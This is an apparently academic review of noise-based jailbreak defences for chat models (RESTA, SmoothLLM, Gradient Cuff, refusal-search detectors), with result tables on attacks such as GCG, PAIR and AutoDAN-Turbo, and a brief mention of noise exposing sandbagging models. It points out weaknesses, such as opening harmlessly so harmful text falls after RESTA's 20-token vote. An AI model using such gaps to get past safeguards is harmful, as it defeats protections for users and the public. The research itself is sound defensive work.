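Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that noise can make models refuse harmful requests less often. Shahani had earlier worked with Tice, Kreer and colleagues on *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). They added Gaussian noise to the weights of models prompted or fine-tuned to underperform on purpose, and performance improved considerably. Shahani and Scheutz reasoned that noise might disrupt refusals as well, because developers also add those late in training.

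They put the noise in the activations, replacing the values A at each layer l with

A′ₗ = Aₗ + εₗ,

where εₗ is isotropic Gaussian noise of scale σ. They drew new noise for each forward pass, which is one run of the model to produce the next token. The prompts were undisguised harmful requests from a collection that Arditi and colleagues had assembled, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. They ran 12 trials at each noise level with different random seeds.

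For each model, the researchers looked for a range of σ that changed the score noticeably but still gave readable answers. The table shows the average share of harmful answers without noise and at the worst noise level they reported. Cohen's d is the average rise divided by its standard deviation across trials. The last column gives the σ at which they calculated d, which wasn't always the worst one.

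| Model | No noise | Worst average | σ at the worst | Cohen's d | σ used for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 5% | 31% | 0.20 | 9.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 6% | 26% | 0.08 | 3.92 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2 27B IT | 2% | 16% | 1.0 | 3.63 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 | 4.15 | 0.0070 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 | 7.22 | 0.0085 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 | 4.15 | 0.0030 |
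| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 30% | 35% | 0.009 | 1.26 | 0.009 |

Shahani and Scheutz gave the largest rise as 27% in the first version of their abstract and 30% in the second, which has a third author. The higher figure fits the first version's data, which show a rise of about 30 percentage points for both Llama models.

A small increase in noise can sharply increase the rate of harmful answers. On Llama-3.1, the rate stayed at 2% with σ = 0.0070 but reached 31% at σ = 0.0095, which is about a third more noise. An operator who tests a model at one noise level therefore learns little about how it will behave at a slightly higher one.

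The effect sizes are far above 0.8, which researchers often call large, but they only measure how big the rise is relative to its variation across draws of noise. Each trial used the same requests with new noise, and without noise every trial gave exactly the same result, so even a d of 9 doesn't show that the rise would be the same with other requests or another judge. Two of the values also seem to be errors. In this design, d should equal the t-statistic divided by √12, and it does for five models. For Llama-3 and Qwen2, the t-statistics imply about 6.8 and 2.9, but both have a d of 4.15. With either set of values, the rises are far too consistent to be random measurement error.

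A bigger worry is that the judge, Llama Guard 2, may label incoherent text as harmful, which would inflate the results at high noise. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge this, and they kept to noise levels with readable output and checked answers by hand. One could estimate the false labels directly by running harmless requests through the same noise and judge.

Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. At every noise level Shahani and Scheutz tried, it either refused coherently or produced gibberish or nothing, with no range in between where it gave harmful answers. They suggest that this is because its developers used reinforcement learning with harmlessness as part of the reward, which may have built refusal more deeply into the weights, but this is a guess from one model. Qwen2.5 also had far more training data than Qwen2 (18 trillion tokens against 7 trillion) and some changes in architecture, which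 might explain the result instead. A narrow harmful range could also have fallen between the noise levels they tested.

Even if Qwen2.5 reliably refuses plain requests with noise added, a jailbreak can still succeed if the noise fails to break its disguise. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Hase and colleagues' embedding-noise defence cut the RS attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 85% to 50%.

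### Did the noise spare everything else?

Shahani and Scheutz argue that noise is especially damaging to safety training, based partly on two experiments with mathematics. In one, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, varying the number of distinct examples and passes through the data. More training helped at first, but under strong noise all the versions scored about the same. They infer that deeper safety training wouldn't protect refusals either, though in the second version of the abstract they say instead that it would add only marginal protection. The experiment involved no safety training, so it supports at most a general point about fine-tuning.

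For the other experiment, they gave 15 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. They report that under noise the model still set up equations and worked through them in a sensible order. It also seemed to correct its own errors more often, probably because it made more of them. In a follow-up with planted mistakes, it corrected about 83% of them with or without low noise.

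Without noise, the maths model solved 4 of the 15 problems. With noise, it solved an average of between 3.2 and 4.2 for σ from 0.004 to 0.006, then 1.8 at 0.007, 0.8 at 0.008 and 1.4 at 0.009. Llama-3.1, which has the same architecture, still refused almost everything at 0.007. At 0.008, when Llama-3.1's harmful answers reached 9%, the maths model had lost most of its correct answers.

This comparison is rough, because the two models have different weights and a long calculation gives noise many more chances to cause an error. But it is evidence against the idea that noise removes safety and leaves other abilities alone. A simpler explanation is that noise disrupts many kinds of behaviour, including refusal, where failure is dangerous.

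### How both results can be right

Lin and colleagues started with prompts that the model answered, whereas Shahani and Scheutz mostly started with prompts that it refused. If noise sometimes flips the model's decision in either direction, harmful answers will fall in the first study and rise in the second.

Let a be the share of prompts that get a harmful answer without noise. Suppose noise stops a share q of those answers and turns a share p of the refusals into harmful answers. The new success rate is

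ASR = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p.

Noise lowers the rate only if aq is greater than (1 − a)p. In most tests of jailbreaks, a is close to 1, so p has little effect. For plain requests to a well-trained model, a is close to 0, so q has little effect and noise can raise the rate but barely lower it.

For example, suppose p is 30%, close to the worst result on Llama-3, and assume q is 90%. The success rate of jailbreak prompts would fall from 94% to 11%, but that of plain harmful requests would rise from 2% to 30%. At that rate, a user who knew nothing about jailbreaks and typed a plain request five times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the noise draws were independent and every request had the same chance of success.

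It is unknown whether an operator would ever see a p that high with embedding noise, which differs from Shahani and Scheutz's noise in several ways. They added noise to every layer, including while the model was writing its answer, so a refusal could go wrong at each new word. Hase and colleagues add noise only to the embeddings of the user's tokens. That noise has to pass through every layer before it affects the output, whereas noise in a late layer affects the output almost directly. Lin and colleagues' result also suggests a difference, since noise in the hidden layers rarely turned jailbreak prompts into refusals.

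The scale of the noise is less reassuring, because Shahani and Scheutz broke refusals with noise comparable in total size to what operators would use as a defence, though spread through the model. Llama-3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so σ = 0.0075 moves each token by about 0.48 at a single layer. That is less than the 0.7 at which Hase and colleagues' isotropic noise began to affect GCG prompts on Vicuna-13B. With independent noise at all 32 layers, the movements would add up to about 2.7 if nothing amplified or damped them, which is near the top of Hase and colleagues' range.

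Values of σ don't transfer between models. Gemma-2 27B needed a σ about 300 times as large as Qwen2 did, perhaps only because its internal values are larger. Determining whether one model is actually more robust than the other would require the lengths of the activations at each layer.

Lin and colleagues also searched for noise that produced a refusal, while Shahani and Scheutz used random noise without selecting it. A search that stops at the first refusal will find one even if most changes do nothing or make matters worse. Unselected noise includes those changes too, so on average it can do harm on the same model where a search succeeds.

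Refusal seems easy to weaken by accident, even when the change to the model isn't random. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes adding fixed vectors to models' activations for harmless purposes, such as making them more willing to follow instructions or getting them to answer in JSON, a standard data format. Every model tested refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, and the compliance vectors reduced refusals more than the JSON vectors did.

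*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a geometry that could fit both results. A basin is a region of activation space in which the model tends to correct small disturbances. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations during an answer to a harmless request sat in basins, and many had a second, shallower basin nearby in the direction of refusal. Shifting the activations at the answer's first token alone could move the answer into the refusal basin. If plain harmful requests and jailbreaks also sit in separate basins, weak noise would leave both where they are, and stronger noise could knock either one out. As the noise increased, a jailbreak near the edge of its basin would leave first. This is conjecture, since the experiment used a chosen shift and no random noise.

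No published study appears to have tested embedding noise on plain harmful requests. The nearest evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, which refused nearly all the GCG and PAIR prompts in Lin and colleagues' comparison even without a defence. Adding Hase and colleagues' defence took GCG's success rate from 3% to 0% and left PAIR's at 0%. When the attacker reran PAIR against the defended model, it reached 2%, too small a rise to mean much. So embedding noise didn't noticeably turn refusals into compliance on that model. But these prompts were failed jailbreaks rather than plain requests, and the defence combines several noisy copies, which would hide occasional flips, so an operator who uses a single copy can't assume the same result.

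An operator could run the missing test with little compute by sending a few hundred plain harmful requests through the model at several noise levels around the planned one, sampling the noise several times for each request, and checking whether the refusal rate drops.

### The refusal has to be there already

Without noise, Mistral 7B Instruct gave harmful answers to 70% of the plain requests in Shahani and Scheutz's experiment, and they saw no sign of a trained refusal mechanism. The DeepSeek version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 71%, compared with 1% for Meta's own chat version.

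Even perfect noise would achieve little for models that often comply with plain harmful requests. If it undid every jailbreak and had no other effect, the success rate would fall to the rate for plain requests, which is 1% or 2% for the Llama models but about 70% for Mistral. Noise could push it lower only by making answers incoherent or by producing new refusals by chance.

Deliberate changes to the activations can't reliably supply missing refusal behaviour either. *COSMIC* (2025) reports an attempt to restore refusal in models that the experimenters had deliberately weakened, by searching for a direction associated with refusal and adding it to the activations. This lowered attack success by only 10% to 20%, though it had little effect on harmless requests. Those models had refused before they were weakened, so the added direction may have revived some remaining refusal behaviour. Random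 embedding noise doesn't target refusal, and a model that never learned to refuse has no such behaviour to revive.

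## Voting over noisy copies of the prompt

An operator who uses one noisy copy of a prompt relies on a single draw of noise, which may fail to stop an attack or even make the model answer a harmful request it would have refused. Hase and colleagues reduce this dependence by running the model on ten noisy copies and choosing each of the answer's first tokens by majority vote. Their method, Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation (RESTA), adapts randomized smoothing, an older technique that classifies many noisy versions of an input and returns the most common label. A chat model produces text instead of a label, so RESTA votes on individual tokens rather than whole answers.

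### How RESTA generates an answer

The procedure has two settings of its own: the number of copies k and the number of protected output tokens l. Hase and colleagues used k = 10 and l = 20 throughout.

1. Look up the embeddings of the whole input, giving the clean sequence e.
2. Make ten copies of e and add independent noise to the user's tokens in each. The copies keep this noise for as long as they are in use.
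3. Run the model on each copy and note the highest-scoring next token.
4. Take the most common of these ten tokens as the next token of the answer.
5. Append that token's embedding, without noise, to all ten copies and to e.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the answer has 20 tokens.
7. Drop the noisy copies and generate the rest from e in the ordinary way.

Step 5 keeps the copies comparable by giving them all the same answer so far. If each copy continued from its own choice, one might soon be partway through an apology while another was listing instructions, and a vote on the fourth token would be meaningless. Sharing the answer also gives the early votes extra weight. If six copies vote for "Sorry" and four for "Sure", all ten continue from "Sorry", and the four that voted for "Sure" will probably produce a refusal too.

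SmoothLLM, the character-noise defence, votes over complete answers. It generates one answer for each garbled copy of the prompt, uses a judge function to classify each answer as a successful jailbreak or not, and returns a random answer from the larger group. The user therefore gets a reply to a garbled version of their question. RESTA needs no judge, and after 20 tokens the model generates from the user's original prompt.

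### Why the opening matters so much

Step 7 looks risky because it gives the model the intact jailbreak prompt again. But Hase and colleagues rely on the model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives good evidence for that tendency. It compared the token probabilities of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their base versions, which had no safety training. The differences were much larger over the first few tokens of an answer than later. Even a base model is likely to continue safely if its answer starts with a phrase such as "I cannot". Safety training seems mostly to make the model more likely to start that way.

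*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mainly changes the start of a response. Developers train models on complete refusals, but the later tokens teach the model little because they are easy to predict from the first few words. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) similarly describes the first few refusal tokens as a learned shortcut that conditions everything after them. GCG exploits this weakness by searching for a string that makes the model open with agreement. RESTA tries to use the same dependence on early tokens to defend the model.

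An answer can still become harmful or turn into a refusal partway through. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that attackers can also get round safety training by creating a harmful continuation partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model will often refuse midway if the operator inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

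This matters for RESTA because the vote ends after a fixed number of tokens, l. An attacker who knows that l is 20 could ask the model to begin with a harmless paragraph, so that the harmful part starts after the vote has ended. The JailbreakBench prompts weren't designed to do this, so Hase and colleagues' tests don't cover it. With models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, the vote ends before the answer begins even if the attacker doesn't ask for a harmless opening, because the first 20 tokens are only the start of the reasoning. An operator could raise l, but each additional protected token would require nine extra token computations.

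### What a majority does to the odds

Suppose that every opening is plainly either compliance or refusal, and that each noisy copy opens with compliance with probability p. The copies have independent noise, so the chance that compliance gets at least six of the ten votes is

P = Σ C(10, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 6 to 10,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of ten.

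| Chance that one copy complies | Compliance wins | Tie | Refusal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| 70% | 85.0% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Voting helps a lot when each noisy copy has a 30% chance of producing a compliant opening. An attacker who sends the prompt five times gets at least one compliant opening 83% of the time if the model uses a single noisy copy, but only about 22% of the time with the vote, if ties count as refusals.

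If the attack succeeds on 70% of noisy copies, the vote favours the attacker by the same margin. A single copy would refuse 30% of the time, but the vote refuses only about 5% of the time. Adding copies makes the outcome more certain in both cases, so voting helps only when the noise defeats the attack in more than half of its draws. This never happens with the flat boundary described in the previous section.

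With an even number of copies, the vote can tie. The published algorithm takes the most common token and doesn't specify how to break ties. If ties go to compliance, the attacker's chance of success in the 30% case rises from 5% to 15%.

Votes can also be split among more than two tokens. If "Sure" gets four votes, "I" gets three and "Sorry" gets three, then "Sure" wins even though six of the ten copies might have led to a refusal. Votes for complying could be split in the same way, which would hurt the attacker. If "I" wins, the model could still comply or refuse, because "I" can lead to "I can" or "I cannot", and the deciding vote comes a token or two later.

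### Results against three attacks

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on the JailbreakBench prompts described earlier. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge and gave it the answer without the request. The table gives attack success rates. "Character vote" is RESTA with character noise in place of embedding noise.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Character vote | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
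| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 94% | 7% | 44% | 9% (hard, σ = 0.8); 2% (hard, σ = 1.0) |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 84.1% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 50% (hard, σ = 0.4); 30.4% (hard, σ = 1.0) |
| Vicuna-13B, RS | 96% | 68% | 73% | 44% (soft, σ = 1.5) |
| Llama-2-7B, RS | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% (orthogonal, σ = 0.05) |

SmoothLLM was about as good as RESTA against GCG, but it reduced quality on ordinary requests much more. RESTA did clearly better against PAIR and against RS on Vicuna. All three defences stopped every RS prompt on Llama-2, so those results don't help in choosing between them. The SmoothLLM figures for RS come from JailbreakBench, so they aren't fully comparable with RESTA's.

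The character vote uses the same ten copies and 20 protected tokens as RESTA, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the noise. With the character vote, 44% of the GCG attacks still worked, against 9% or less with RESTA. SmoothLLM also changes characters, but it cut GCG's success rate to 7%. It used somewhat more noise (10% of characters instead of 8%) and a different kind (scattered swaps instead of a continuous stretch). It also never returns to the original prompt, whereas the character vote restores the intact GCG string after 20 tokens. These results can't show which difference mattered most. RESTA also restores the string, so doing that evidently doesn't make the defence fail when the response opens with a firm refusal.

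An operator couldn't get all of RESTA's figures from one configuration, because the table uses different kinds of noise against PAIR and RS. Hase and colleagues found that hard directional noise had the largest advantage against PAIR and soft directional noise did against RS. A service has to choose a setting before it knows which attack it will face.

### Why fluent attacks survive better

A GCG string works only because of the precise effect of its tokens on the model, so adding noise to their embeddings usually destroys it. This leaves the request in plain words, which the model can refuse. PAIR's prompts are fluent text, often with an invented situation that makes the request look acceptable. Many words in the prompt support the same story, so it can survive noise that obscures several of them. Noise that leaves ordinary requests understandable, as the operator wants, also tends to leave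 a well-written jailbreak understandable. RS prompts contain both a readable template and a tuned string, and RESTA's result against them on Vicuna (44%) falls between its two results against PAIR.

The GCG results make it less likely that the PAIR prompts survived because Vicuna would have answered the underlying requests anyway. Both sets of prompts come from the same benchmark of harmful goals, but with hard noise at σ = 1.0 only 2% of GCG prompts succeeded, compared with 30.4% of PAIR prompts. If Vicuna readily answered such requests once the noise had disrupted the attack, many more GCG prompts should have succeeded. Some of the GCG failures may have been incoherent answers, but the gap is large.

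GCG is also the attack against which an operator least needs RESTA. Hase and colleagues found that a filter on improbable text caught all the GCG prompts while rejecting fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. Against PAIR and RS, the filter rejected ordinary prompts about as often as attacks, or more often. RESTA's value therefore depends mostly on the fluent attacks, 30% to 50% of which still worked on Vicuna with RESTA in place.

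Results on newer models give further reason to doubt that voting helps against fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts included role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The judge was Llama-Guard-3, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

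Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, raised the average attack success rate from 13.3% to 15.2%. Granite's rate fell from 56% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance, and Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues explain that swapping a few characters doesn't change what a role-play means, so all the copies carry the same attack and the vote reflects the model's existing tendency to comply or refuse.

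That explains the lack of improvement but not Phi-4's rise. The vote lets a prompt through only if the model complies with at least about half of the noisy copies. Either the noise broke refusals, or Phi-4 usually answers these prompts and happened to refuse them in the undefended run. The rise may also be partly luck. The test that Pratap and colleagues used for Granite gives a p-value of about 0.03 for Phi-4, which isn't strong evidence because Phi-4's increase is the largest among 30 combinations of model and defence.

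Changing how the copies are made didn't solve the problem. In self-denoised smoothing, the model fills in randomly masked words before the vote. This halved the attack success rate on Granite to 28% but raised it on Phi-4 to 36%. Pratap and colleagues point out that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt nearly determines the missing 30%, so the model can rebuild the attack. In semantic smoothing, a model rewrites the prompt several times while preserving its meaning. The average attack success rate rose to 16%, which is unsurprising because the attack works through the prompt's meaning.

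The audit shows that voting helps little when the model responds to the copies in the same way, and that four of the six models had almost no room for improvement on this set of prompts. It doesn't show that RESTA would fail on Phi-4 or Granite, because none of these defences adds noise to embeddings, and embedding noise did better than character noise against PAIR on Vicuna.

### Later tests of RESTA

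Lin and colleagues appear to have run the only later test of RESTA on text models, comparing it with their own detector. Their RESTA figures for Vicuna-13B match those of Hase and colleagues to the nearest percentage point on GCG, PAIR and RS, and to the decimal on both tests of ordinary requests. They were probably copied from the original paper, so the test isn't quite a replication. The new results are for Qwen2.5-7B and for two further attacks, I-FSJ and AutoDAN-Turbo.

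| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, I-FSJ | 95% | 55% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, I-FSJ | 98% | 84% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 24% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RS | 85% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, I-FSJ | 91% | 60% | 38% |
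| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 53% | 49% |

RESTA did better than SmoothLLM in all nine rows, but in four of them by only three or four points. It sharply reduced I-FSJ's success rate on every model. I-FSJ puts special control tokens into the user's text alongside its worked examples, and RESTA may stop it by adding noise to those tokens. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines persuasive strategies, fell much less. On Qwen2.5 it still succeeded nearly half the time, which again suggests that attacks based on meaning survive the noise best.

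Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against models defended by RESTA, so that the attacks could adjust to it. PAIR's success rate rose from 30% to 36% on Vicuna and from 22% to 24% on Qwen2.5. AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 44% to 48% on Vicuna but fell from 49% to 46% on Qwen2.5. These changes are small, and giving the attacker more information can hardly have caused the fall, so at least some of them must be due to chance. Both attacks look for persuasive wording, and neither was redesigned to exploit the fixed 20-token limit or to search for prompts that still work under most draws of noise.

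### The computing cost

A token step is one computation of the next token for one sequence. An undefended answer of m tokens takes m steps. With k noisy copies and l protected tokens, RESTA takes k × l steps for the protected opening and m − l for the rest, so the total is m + l(k − 1). With ten copies and 20 protected tokens, RESTA adds 180 steps to any answer of at least 20 tokens.

| Length of answer | Undefended | RESTA | Increase |
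|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | 150 | 330 | 120% |
| 500 tokens | 500 | 680 | 36% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,048 | 2,228 | 9% |

SmoothLLM with ten copies would need 1,500 steps for the 150-token answer, plus the judging of the ten answers. It also can't show the user anything until all ten are finished, whereas RESTA can display each token as soon as the vote on it is over.

The step count leaves out the work of processing the prompt. The model processes ten noisy copies and the clean one, so for a 1,000-token message it has to process 11,000 tokens instead of 1,000. When a user asks for a short summary of a long document, this will be most of the computation. The system prompt needs less computation when it comes before the user's message, as it does in the templates for Vicuna and Llama-2. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so noise in the user's message can't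 affect the system prompt's internal values, and the operator can compute them once and reuse them for every copy.

How long the user waits depends on the hardware. A graphics card can process the ten copies at the same time, and if it has capacity to spare, the protected opening may take little longer than usual. On a busy server, the copies take up memory and computing power that would otherwise serve other customers.

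## Noise aimed at particular prompts

RESTA adds noise to every prompt, even though most of a service's users ask ordinary questions. An operator can instead use noise only to examine a prompt, then answer from the original embeddings if nothing looks wrong. An ordinary request that passes the check gets the same answer the undefended model would give. The operator also avoids the risk that noise makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, because the final answer never comes from a noisy prompt.

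### Searching for a change that makes the model refuse

When Lin and colleagues scanned noise strengths, they could always find an embedding change that turned a successful jailbreak into a refusal, but never found one that made the model refuse an ordinary prompt. They built a detector on this difference. It changes the embedding of the last token or a randomly chosen one, runs the model, and checks whether the reply is a refusal. It keeps trying new changes until the model refuses or it reaches a fixed limit on tries. If the model refuses, the operator rejects the prompt. Otherwise, the original prompt goes to the model.

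To reduce the number of tries needed, Lin and colleagues looked for a pattern in the roughly 1,000 successful changes from their scans. They matched each changed embedding to the nearest token in the vocabulary. After a small change, the nearest token was usually still the original one. The remaining embeddings clustered around a few other tokens, which they call anchor tokens. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer, the fragment "oH" accounted for 52% of the cases they counted, "wohl" for 27% and "irement" for 11%. On Qwen2.5, the most common anchor was "aquarium", at 59%.

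None of these is obviously connected to refusing. Lin and colleagues report the pattern only for changes that worked, so it could just reflect where large changes land in the embedding table. Matching the failed changes to tokens in the same way would test this. The anchors do carry over to a related model, though, with an 87% success rate when the team reused those from Qwen2.5-7B to defend Qwen3-8B.

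The search has two stages. The first moves the token's embedding towards each anchor in four steps and tests the model's reply at every step, which takes about 16 tries. If none produces a refusal, the second stage picks random noise strengths between −30 and +30, and narrows that range whenever the model's reply is gibberish. The detection rate reached about 90% with a budget of 50 tries and kept rising up to a budget of 300.

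Their search is much faster than a brute-force scan only on the harder prompts. On Vicuna, it took an average of 4.5 tries to reach 90% of its final detection rate, while brute force took 4.6. To reach the full rate, it took 10.5 tries and brute force took 19.7. The brute-force averages also help estimate what share of changes produce a refusal. If only 3% did, a search would need about 33 tries on average. Brute force averaged between 1.6 and 5.6 tries to reach most of its detections, so on most of these prompts far more than 3% of changes must produce a refusal.

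The table shows how many successful jailbreak prompts the detector caught and how many ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | RS | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

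The Llama-2 figures for GCG and PAIR mean little, because those attacks almost never succeeded against that model even without a defence.

The detector's other results are much better than RESTA's. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 69% to 0% with the detector and to 30% with RESTA. On Qwen2.5, RS's success rate fell from 85% to 2% with the detector and to 50% with RESTA. AutoDAN-Turbo, which relies on persuasion, was again the hardest attack to stop. It still succeeded 29% of the time on Qwen2.5, because for nearly half of its successful prompts the search found no change that brought back a refusal.

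Guard models, separate models trained to spot harmful content, also miss many AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. Lin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of them on Vicuna, 32% on Llama-2 and 18% on Qwen2.5. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict, caught 65% to 76%, at least as many as the noise search. But it also wrongly flagged 38% of AlpacaEval prompts and 24% of IFEval prompts.

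### What the search costs ordinary users

The detector stops as soon as it finds a refusal, so it usually detects a jailbreak within a few tries. An ordinary prompt produces no refusal, so the detector runs every try up to its limit. Since most prompts are ordinary, a service would average close to 50 tries per message, or 300 with the larger limit.

Those tries can take less compute than their number suggests. When the detector changes only the last token of the user's message, the server can reuse its work on everything earlier, so each try needs little more than the opening of a reply. If 20 tokens are enough to recognise a refusal, 50 tries take 1,000 token steps and 300 take 6,000, whereas RESTA adds 180. Changing a random token earlier in the prompt takes more compute, because the server must reprocess everything after it. An operator could also generate the normal answer during the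 search and hold it back until the search ends.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tries, as does an attacker's chance of success. If the tries were independent, a 1% chance of a false alarm over 50 tries would imply about 0.02% per try, and nearly 6% over 300 tries.

Tries on the same prompt aren't really independent, and a few sensitive prompts probably cause most of the alarms. A long search is especially harmful for those prompts. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and 2% of the random changes would make the model refuse. A single change would rarely lead to a rejection, but trying 50 would lead to one 64% of the time.

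Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most rejections are mistaken when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector catches 65% of jailbreaks. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would reject 65 jailbreaks and 999 ordinary requests, so about 94% of its rejections would be wrong. Sending flagged prompts to a slower second check would probably be better than refusing them outright.

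Lin and colleagues measured false alarms only on AlpacaEval and IFEval, so we can infer little from their results about users such as the nurse. A better test would measure the false-alarm rate at each budget on several hundred harmless questions about drugs, weapons, crime and computer security.

The same concern applies more strongly to Lin and colleagues' version for closed models, whose embeddings an operator can't change. It runs the search on an open model, converts the changed embeddings back into words, and sends the altered prompts to the closed model. Sending one altered prompt per request caught 33% of PAIR jailbreaks on GPT-4.1. Sending many, and flagging the request if the model refused any of them, caught 71%. With Qwen2.5 as both the open model and the target, this method caught 71% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, compared with 52% for the original detector. However, each extra altered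 prompt also makes it more likely that a harmless request will be flagged, and the results for this version cover only jailbreaks.

### Measuring how sharply the refusal rate changes

An older detector uses a fixed number of random changes and asks how much they alter the model's refusal rate. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the fact that a chat model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. They generate N answers to the prompt and compute

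f(e) = 1 − (Y₁ + … + Y_N) / N,

where e is the prompt's embeddings and Yᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "Sorry", and 0 if not. So f is the share of answers that aren't refusals.

In the first step, the detector rejects the prompt if f is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time. If the prompt passes, the second step estimates the gradient of f, which measures how steeply f changes as the embeddings move. It draws P random vectors u₁, …, u_P from a standard normal distribution, adds each in turn to the embeddings at a small scale μ, and measures f again:

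g = (1/P) Σ [(f(e + μuᵢ) − f(e)) / μ] uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to P.

Unlike RESTA, Gradient Cuff adds the same random vector to every token's embedding. It rejects the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold t.

Hu and colleagues used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02. On Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which have 4,096-dimensional embeddings, this noise moves each token's embedding by about 1.28, well within the range where Hase and colleagues' noise disrupted GCG prompts. Hu and colleagues print the formula without the factor 1/P, but the lengths they report fit the averaged version. That version gives a length of about 1,012 when the model complies with the original prompt all ten times and refuses every noisy version all ten times, and the largest value in their results is 1,013.

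This makes the thresholds easier to interpret. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so

‖g‖ ≈ (√d / (μ√P)) × Δ ≈ 1,012 × Δ,

where Δ is the root-mean-square change in f across the ten noisy versions. To choose t, Hu and colleagues ran the detector on ordinary prompts and set the threshold so that it rejected no more than 5% of them in total. This gave 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna. In terms of Δ, the detector rejects a prompt when noise changes its refusal rate by more than about 42 percentage points on Llama-2, or 13 on Vicuna.

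The reported lengths are also evidence about the shape of the regions where jailbreaks succeed. On Llama-2, the median length for GCG prompts was the maximum, 1,013, so for at least half of the prompts, all ten random directions completely changed the model's behaviour. The length alone doesn't show which way it changed, but *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes plots in which the share of answers that weren't refusals was highest at the original GCG prompts and dropped quickly as noise moved them away. For ordinary prompts, the share stayed close to 1.

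If the boundary were flat, as described earlier, fewer than one prompt in 1,000 would be refused ten times out of ten. GCG prompts on Llama-2 therefore seem to lie in pockets that are narrow in nearly every direction. This is stronger evidence than RESTA's success against GCG, because this test would count gibberish as compliance, since it contains no refusal phrases.

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN (which repeatedly scores and revises readable prompts, and predates AutoDAN-Turbo), TAP (which explores a branching tree of rewrites), Base64 (which encodes the request as a string of letters and digits) and translation into German, French, Swedish and Chinese. The table gives the share of prompts that either the detector or the model refused. SmoothLLM had the same number of model calls.

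| Attack | Llama-2, Gradient Cuff | Llama-2, SmoothLLM | Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna-7B, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 88.6% | 49.2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 59.6% | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 54.6% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary prompts | 2.2% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

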